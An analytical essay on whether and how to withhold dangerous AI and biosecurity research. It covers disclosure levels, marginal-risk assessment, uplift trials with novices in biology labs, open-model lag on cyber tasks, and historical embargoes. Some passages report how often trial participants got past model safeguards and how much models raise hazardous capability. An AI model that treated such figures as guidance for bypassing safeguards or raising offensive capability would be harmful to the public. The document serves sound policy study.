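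The white paper separates the last two tasks because they require different expertise. It asks peer reviewers to judge how thoroughly authors discuss the risks, and leaves the decision about publication to a panel from several fields. The panel shouldn't rely only on the risks that authors report, since authors who fear rejection would then have a reason to hide them. The white paper also warns that a discussion of risk could become a "roadmap" for misuse, and suggests showing reviewers the full discussion but redacting parts of it before publication. The computing figure poses a similar problem, because it helps reviewers estimate who could afford to build a similar model but could also help people who want to build one.

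Authors would focus on what their paper adds and cite earlier work on the technology's general dangers rather than repeat generic warnings. This risks the problem of the moving baseline, in which every small step looks harmless. The white paper acknowledges that a small improvement could push a harmful technology into widespread use, and leaves such cases to the separate review.

### The four-level disclosure ladder

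Navaie's ladder sets out four levels of disclosure for safety research. What readers can verify depends on what they receive:

| Level | What the team releases | What an ordinary reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | Almost everything, by running the tests again |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would increase capability, and with a logged reason | The reasoning, and any test that doesn't need the missing parts |
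| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who repeat the work or try to break it | Whether outsiders say they confirmed the result |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material later | At first only that the restriction exists, and later the result itself |

L1 restricts content, L2 restricts the audience and L3 restricts timing, so a team can combine them. A higher level isn't always less open, since a team at L3 may publish everything in six months while a team at L2 may never publish everything. No level covers a result that should stay secret permanently, although a delay that ends only when "risks reduce" could have that effect.

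Outsiders often don't check the claims in open papers, which weakens the common objection that restrictions prevent such checks. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks ran up to 27.8%. Still, a restricted result that three outside teams have repeated may be more trustworthy than an open one that nobody has tested. An open paper does have the advantage that anyone can investigate it if they become suspicious later. Navaie calls the ladder a proposal, not a validated intervention, so it remains uncertain whether it would improve research.

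### A cheap way to raise a hazardous capability

Suppose a university team finds a training method that raises an open-weights model's success rate on a set of tests of exploiting software flaws from 15% to 45%. The extra training costs only $2,000.

At L0, the team would publish the method, training code, data, weights and tests. Other researchers could repeat the training, find mistakes and study why the method works so well. Researchers would lose nothing, but anyone could download the improved model and use it without paying the $2,000.

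At L1, the team would publish the tests and both success rates, but leave out the method, training data and weights. Readers could run the original model on the tests and confirm the 15%. They would have to take the 45% on trust, and they couldn't study the cause of the improvement. Some danger would also remain, because a skilled attacker who learns that $2,000 is enough has a good reason to look for the method. The team could leave out the cost, but then the public wouldn't know how easily others might do the same.

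At L2, the team would also give the withheld material to, say, three outside laboratories under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratories could repeat the training and publish whether they reached roughly 45% for a similar cost. This would be a real check on the result, but researchers who weren't invited couldn't contribute ideas, and one of them might be the person best able to design a defence. The team could reduce the risk of a leak by instead hosting the improved model and letting the laboratories send it new tests. The laboratories could then check its success rate, but not the cost or the method.

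At L3, the team would announce that it was withholding a method for improving attacks on software and would reconsider in six months. It could still warn software makers about the flaws the model had found. Readers could verify almost nothing at first, and other researchers would lose six months or waste time rediscovering the method. The team could also publish a hash of each withheld file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, so readers could later confirm that the released files matched the originals. The hashes would also help the team prove it had the result first, which would address the Partnership's worry that researchers who hold back for safety may lose credit.

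The team would probably do best to publish the redacted paper now, have the three laboratories check the result, and set a date for reconsidering the rest. That review should depend on whether software makers have repaired the flaws. Waiting for the model to become safe would be a mistake, since nobody can recall an open-weights model.

### When the controls gain little

If the availability argument holds for the exact material a team wants to restrict, restricting it achieves little. Redacting a method is nearly pointless if the likely attackers can already find and use a complete version online. Structured access does little if those attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards. After the LLaMA leak, Meta's approval process mainly slowed down researchers who followed the rules.

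The controls can still help if only some likely attackers have the knowledge. For instance, withholding the weights would hinder attackers who know the method but can't train the model themselves.

If a rival is about to publish, a delay can prevent misuse only until the rival publishes. In the earlier example, publication added 0.1 expected misuses a year. A six-month delay would prevent about 0.05 if nobody else published, but only about 0.008 if a rival published after one month. The team would still have to pay for the review and draw up the confidentiality agreements. An event-based release limits the waste, since the team can publish as soon as the rival does.

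Delay also does little to help defenders if they don't know what to prepare for. With realistic fake video, there is no software maker to warn, and the Partnership points out that finding people who could help may require announcing the danger.

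## How much AI adds to what is already available

Researchers can partly measure whether attackers already have what they need by giving one group a new source of help, limiting another to existing sources, and comparing the results. Most of these trials concern biology, and nearly all test access to an AI model, not to a research paper. Models released up to mid-2025 helped people a great deal with written problems and much less, if at all, with work in a physical laboratory.

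### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for working out what a release adds. They designed it to assess the marginal risk of misuse from models with open weights, and it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the model.
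3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against whatever it adds.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. Abusers had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using early machine-learning techniques. They still judged that open image models added considerable risk, because someone could adapt such a model to depict a particular person, and others with no technical skill could then use the adapted version. This is a good counterexample to the availability argument, since the new tool made the abuse much easier even though tools for it were already widespread.

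"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the models as well, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with them. The judgement assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs checking again, because AI systems found dozens of flaws in DARPA's contest in 2025.

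Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They stressed that the gaps didn't make those studies wrong, but did mean that they hadn't shown that open models increase the risk. An incomplete study doesn't show that the risk is low either, although people who favour release sometimes read it that way.

The method has limits that its designers acknowledged. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model. It also misses dangers nobody has thought of, because its first step is to name the threat.

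### How the baseline changes the answer

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with the internet, closed models or another reference point. The choice of reference point can decide the result, as scores show in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, some with only the internet and others with several AI models as well. On a set of questions about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%.

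| Baseline | Score (%) | Novices with models, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 10.4 | about four times as high |
| Experts with the internet only | 31.0 | about a third higher |
| AI models working alone, on average | 41.1 | almost the same |

Novices did far better with the models than with the internet alone, but no better than if they had simply copied a model's answers. If the baseline is updated to include models already available, one more of the same quality would therefore appear to add very little. The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look better than they were, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

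What is already available also depends on the safeguards on other companies' models. In the same trial, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds little if closed models already answer dangerous questions, but it adds more if their developers later strengthen the safeguards.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to critics' tests of their chatbots by saying that the outputs reflected publicly available information and didn't enable real-world harm. The information may well have been public, but one of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, and so wouldn't have searched for. In Transformer's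 *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio likewise saw a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting one complete answer and searching for the pieces.

### The trials of 2024

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people in these trials perform a task when they have a model or a piece of information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support.

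*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is an early study from RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers assigned experts to 15 small teams, which played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three). RAND concluded that the models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

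Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The report also cautioned that its results were sensitive to the individuals involved, and *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, an online forum post, highlighted this limitation. One unusually able biologist could affect a team's plan more than the model did.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with individuals, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and 50 at student level. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Participants completed five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those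 without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI said that the trial could have detected only very large effects.

The experts gained more than the students, but this may have little to do with expertise. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students' version could refuse them. Participants found detailed scientific papers on dangerous pathogens more easily than OpenAI had expected. This supports the argument that the information is already available, at least to people who have studied some biology.

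Walsh (2024) argued that both studies were useful for designing better research but not conclusive. In a review, Hooker and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Cohere, also called research in this area nascent and often speculative, but they took it to suggest that current models posed no immediate risk. That is hard to infer from weak studies, because they could miss a real risk.

### Larger gains on written tasks

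Newer models produced clearer effects. In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. By Anthropic's measure, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The paper also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift.

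Zhang and colleagues covered many more subjects, testing 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did a single longer task. Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

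The novices beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to get the models' best answers or overruling correct ones. People who become more skilled with AI could therefore gain more from the same models.

These trials can be information hazards too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that publishing how much AI helps novices creates an attention hazard. They published because they thought hiding the result would leave governments unprepared, and they gave only overall figures and no instructions. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme for a similar reason, so outsiders can't judge for themselves whether a higher score in its trial would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

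### Two trials in a physical laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three with only the internet.

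The final difference between the groups was one person, so the results show very little. The team learned more about how to design trials. Staff helped participants who got stuck, and most of the internet group eventually finished, which left little room for the model to improve on their performance. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI.

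A much larger trial had the opposite problem. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to AI. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

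The group with AI could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not ask questions on them. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The team's preregistered main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Success rates did not differ statistically significantly on any single task either. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

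A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

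### What a null result can show

Because only nine of 153 people succeeded, the trial by Hong and colleagues can rule out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

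The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. For the core tasks taken together, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. More participants or more time might have solved this problem. An easier task might have too, but people might have learned less from it about dangerous work.

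Participants in the trial were also paid by the hour to try, and were given a laboratory and materials. Outside the trial, AI might lead more people to attempt something dangerous, for instance by making it look feasible, and comparing success rates would not reveal this. But attackers would also have to obtain equipment and materials without being noticed, which the participants never had to do.

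Since then the models have improved. SecureBio and others wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether someone can work out why an experiment has gone wrong, including by using knowledge that doesn't appear in papers. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Hong's trial, scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models of 2026 at between 55% and 61%.

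These scores don't translate directly into laboratory success. Models that outscored the experts on the test gave Hong's novices little measurable help. The novices may have struggled to describe their problem or to recognise a bad answer, whereas experts write the test questions. Still, a trial of mid-2025 models doesn't prove that the models of late 2026 are harmless, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

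The developers have been more cautious in their safeguards than in their public replies to critics. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This uncertainty is compatible with Hong's result. A company can reasonably take precautions against an effect nobody has yet measured, but the precautions are not evidence that the effect exists.

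### Can written instructions replace skill?

How people interpret the laboratory trials depends largely on what they think stops novices. One view is that novices lack tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* draws on the history of weapons programmes. A Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't make the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years.

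She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have habits that affect an experiment without their realising it. Teams have shared knowledge that no member holds alone, and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Organisations have their own ways of working. In her view, AI supplies only more written instructions, which beginners can't check and which somebody must still adapt to local equipment and conditions. She adds that most assessments stop at producing a dangerous organism, although turning one into a weapon takes many more steps.

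Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and to scientists' success in writing down how to construct viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus. The models could explain in words what, on the opposing view, people can learn only by doing.

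Neither side's evidence quite settles the dispute. Brent and McKelvey showed that a model can give correct instructions, but not that a novice could follow them. Their Norwegian case concerns chemistry, and one success doesn't show how many others failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet case concerns factory production in a secret state programme with organisational problems, so it applies less clearly to a small group with more modest aims. It also predates AI that can suggest what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph.

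Hong's trial provides evidence for both sides. Growing cells was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that beginners can learn some practical skill from videos. Nine novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, but 144 did not, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks were simpler than the real work.

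Lack of practical skill wasn't the only reason participants failed. Those with AI often struggled with a task that required them to choose the right pieces of DNA, because the models gave them incorrect sequences and materials. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They found that models frequently gave wrong advice and inferred that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The cause of failure matters for forecasting, since more accurate models will help novices who fail because of wrong advice but may not much help those who lack practical skill.

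Both sides expect AI to be useful to people who already have skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks experts are better placed to interpret a model's output, though they must still test it in the laboratory. In their earlier preprint, Brent and McKelvey criticized existing tests for overlooking the help AI gives to skilled people. The large trials since 2024 have studied novices, so they provide little evidence about trained biologists who lack one particular technique, who may be the people a model or a paper helps most.

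### From access to a model to reading a paper

The trials are limited evidence about the effect of publishing a paper, because papers and chatbots help people in different ways. A chatbot answers follow-up questions and adapts its advice to the user, but it also makes mistakes. A paper gives every reader the same text and can't help someone who misunderstands it, though its methods are probably more reliable than those a chatbot suggests.

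The trials also measure a different kind of help from what a new paper could give. OpenAI distinguished between making known threats more accessible and enabling new ones, and it deliberately tested only the first. Its participants looked for information that already existed. A new result, as far as anyone knows, isn't available anywhere else, so a finding that GPT-4 adds little to the internet doesn't imply that a new paper adds little. The finding may even be a reason for more caution about publishing, because if models mostly repackage what is in print, a published discovery will soon be available through them, explained at whatever level the user needs.

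One task in Zhang's trial bears more directly on publishing papers. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, including the group without AI. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. This was the only one of the eight problem sets on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggested this was because participants already had the paper, which models would otherwise have helped them find.

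If that explanation is right, the right paper can help a novice as much as a model can. That would count against the view that models are dangerous and papers are harmless. But the evidence is thin. The trial had no group that attempted the problem without the paper, so the paper's contribution is unknown. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and the models sometimes refused to answer.

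To test directly whether an unpublished paper adds to what is already available, researchers could give all participants the internet and a current AI model, but give only half of them the paper. Both groups need the model because future readers will have one. If the group without the paper did just as well, that would be good evidence that the knowledge was already available to people like the participants. For a truly dangerous result, researchers would have to use a harmless stand-in of similar difficulty.

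Most authors won't be able to run a full trial before they publish, but they could ask a trusted colleague from a neighbouring field to try to reach the result using public sources and a current model, without seeing the paper. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, the argument that the knowledge is already available is strong for that result. Failure is weaker evidence against it, because somebody with more time or a better model might still succeed.

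## How long withholding keeps a result from others

A colleague or rival laboratory that can't reach a result in an afternoon might reach it in six months. If others soon rediscover a withheld result, secrecy only delays their access to it. Laboratories seldom reveal when they discovered a method, so the best available estimates of the delay rely on AI models, which have release dates and test scores. In 2026 most of these estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A withheld method can spread faster or much more slowly than that.

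### The lag between closed and open models

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

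Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. For the 2026 estimate, it tested two Chinese models on 70 short, single-skill tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

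Later results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to assess GLM-5.2's successor. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser but remained well behind the leading American models.

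The lag varies widely around the average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score and the release of the open model's weights. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 64 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's index understates the gap by as much, four months could be nearly eight.

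### Why the lag is only a rough guide

These figures measure how long it takes until anyone can download a model of a given strength. A method may stay secret for more or less time than that. A developer can learn a method long before it can afford to use it, in which case the lag overstates how long the secret lasted. A developer can also match a rival's score without ever learning the rival's method, by using a different method or by training on the answers of the rival's model.

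Measuring the delay by release dates introduces another error, because closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. Suppose a laboratory discovers a method six months before it releases a model that uses it, and an open model catches up four months after the release. The secret has lasted ten months, although the release dates are only four months apart. Another closed laboratory may also have found the method within weeks and said nothing, so outsiders wouldn't know that a second laboratory had it.

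The lag also describes abilities that many rich companies are competing to build, whereas an obscure result that nobody else is looking for could stay secret for years. The lag is a better guide to discoveries that a model makes with little human help, such as a software flaw, because anyone with an equally capable model could give it the same task if they thought to.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also showed that results improved with more training and with more time spent on reasoning. But it didn't disclose the algorithm or the training problems, and it showed users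 only a summary of the reasoning. One reason it gave for hiding the full reasoning was competitive advantage.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining the method. In the simplest version, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program checked the final results of mathematics problems and ran code against tests. Training then made the better answers more likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. This version's score on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 itself, which had further stages of training, scored 79.8%, about the same as the full version of o1.

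The 130 days don't measure how long it takes to rediscover such a method from scratch. DeepSeek had a head start, since in February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI had probably started on the idea even earlier. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, apparently a forerunner of o1, so the secret may have been at least 14 months old when R1 came out. Outsiders also don't know how closely the two methods match.

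DeepSeek's paper made the method available to people who could never have developed it. Within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that he and his colleagues had used it to teach a small model to reason through a number game, with less than $30 of computing. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which could save others from trying them. However, Moonshot AI described a similar method that same week, so the public would probably have learned most of it even if DeepSeek had not published.

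### How a withheld method spreads

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies withheld their methods and the exact dates. When two teams find something within months of each other, a third may soon find it too, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. But both companies had unusually capable models, so most other groups may have to wait until they have better models.

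Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including know-how that was never written down. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. A confidentiality agreement can forbid researchers to hand over documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed. California, where many leading laboratories have their offices, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

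A withheld result can start to leak once it is shared privately. Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, with several cryptographers in November 2026, according to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough soon followed. Someone who said he had been briefed on the paper posted a hash of its title, and somebody recovered the title the next morning, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. People can guess a short title and check each guess by hashing it. Anthropic published that evening. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers had learned of the finding after a workshop in mid-November, so the secret lasted about two weeks after it left the company. The method doesn't seem to have leaked before publication,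 and the attack turned out to be completely impractical.

A developer can copy some of a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better model's answers, without knowing how those abilities arose. DeepSeek trained a small model on the answers of its larger model R1, and the small model solved 72.6% of the competition problems. The same small model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to it directly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said web pages in its training data might have contained those outputs. OpenAI's o1 hid its full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that part.

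**News that something works can help others even without the details.** Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth a large investment, though not how to do it. A vague warning can reveal even more. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called recent AI discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect information. The NSA didn't name the algorithms at risk, so experts searched its wording for clues. Within days several cryptographers had pointed to P-256, a standard used across the web, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Nobody with inside knowledge had confirmed the guess. If the guess is right, the warning has helped attackers work out where to look, but has also helped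 browser makers work out what to replace.

### Why laboratories stopped publishing their methods

When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and the mix of training data. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

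In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, which its competitor OpenAI used to build the GPT models. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the story: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

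The motive seems to have been mainly commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the newspaper's claim that the company held back work showing that its own models were weaker than others, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. Safety could justify delaying a paper on a rival's weaknesses until the rival has fixed them, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding an unflattering test score.

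A laboratory's motive for withholding a training method is harder to identify, because someone who fears faster AI development and someone who wants to protect profits would both keep a good method from competitors. The laboratory's actions during the delay are better evidence of its motive. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses in cryptography to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and sped up the replacement of their own encryption. A laboratory that only wanted an advantage over its competitors would have had little reason to do this.

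A method withheld for profit stays secret just as well as one withheld for safety. The commercial motive may even be more reliable, since it gives a company a reason to keep paying for security. But the motive disappears once secrecy stops being profitable, for instance when a company that has fallen behind publishes everything to attract users.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results shortly before the Second World War. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed nuclear fission. If each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled Germany, wanted scientists outside Germany to withhold their measurements of these neutrons. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February. In March he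 and Enrico Fermi, who was sceptical, agreed to delay papers they had already sent to a journal.

That same month, Joliot's group published its finding that fission released neutrons. When Szilard's allies asked again, Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. This was a poor version of the availability argument, because the news was only that another team had detected neutrons, which was much less useful than a count of how many each fission released. In April the French group published its count of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but encouraging to anyone who wanted a chain reaction. Szilard and Fermi gave up and let their papers appear. Also in April, two scientists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the German army that recent nuclear physics might lead to an explosive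 far more powerful than any existing one.

Szilard's campaign delayed two papers by about a month. It failed because it needed everyone's agreement, and one capable group refused. The Americans did better in 1940, after the war had begun, when Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them. Authors could keep their claim to priority because a journal could record when a paper arrived and print it after the war.

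Withholding one measurement may have mattered a great deal, even though the general idea of a chain reaction had been in print since 1939. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Fermi found that pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that probably contained impurities and judged it unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result influenced that choice, since cost also played a part.

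The embargo also drew attention to the research it was meant to hide. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research later that year. Its spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive.

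Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists had published a great deal on fission and then stopped. Silence about a training method reveals less today because AI laboratories already withhold most of their methods for commercial reasons. A laboratory that normally publishes its safety research would attract more notice if it suddenly stopped.

### What a few months are worth

A withheld result stays unavailable to the public until somebody publishes it, even if others rediscover it sooner. Suppose another laboratory rediscovers a method every four months, and each has a 50% chance of publishing straight away. On average, the method then becomes public after eight months. If each has only a 10% chance of publishing, the average is 40 months. Companies that compete by publishing their models, as DeepSeek does, therefore shorten this delay far more than equally capable companies that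 don't publish.

Even after publication, people with few resources may need longer to benefit. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models generally lag by about 4.4 months. But the weights of the open model Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run. The best open model that fits on a single AI processor scored 23 points below the top model on one index. A criminal could rent computing power instead, but the provider might notice.

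Four months can be plenty of time for people who defend software. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Companies can often write a patch within weeks, so they could fix many weaknesses in that time. A hospital or small business gains much less if it has no access to those models and is told nothing about the weaknesses.

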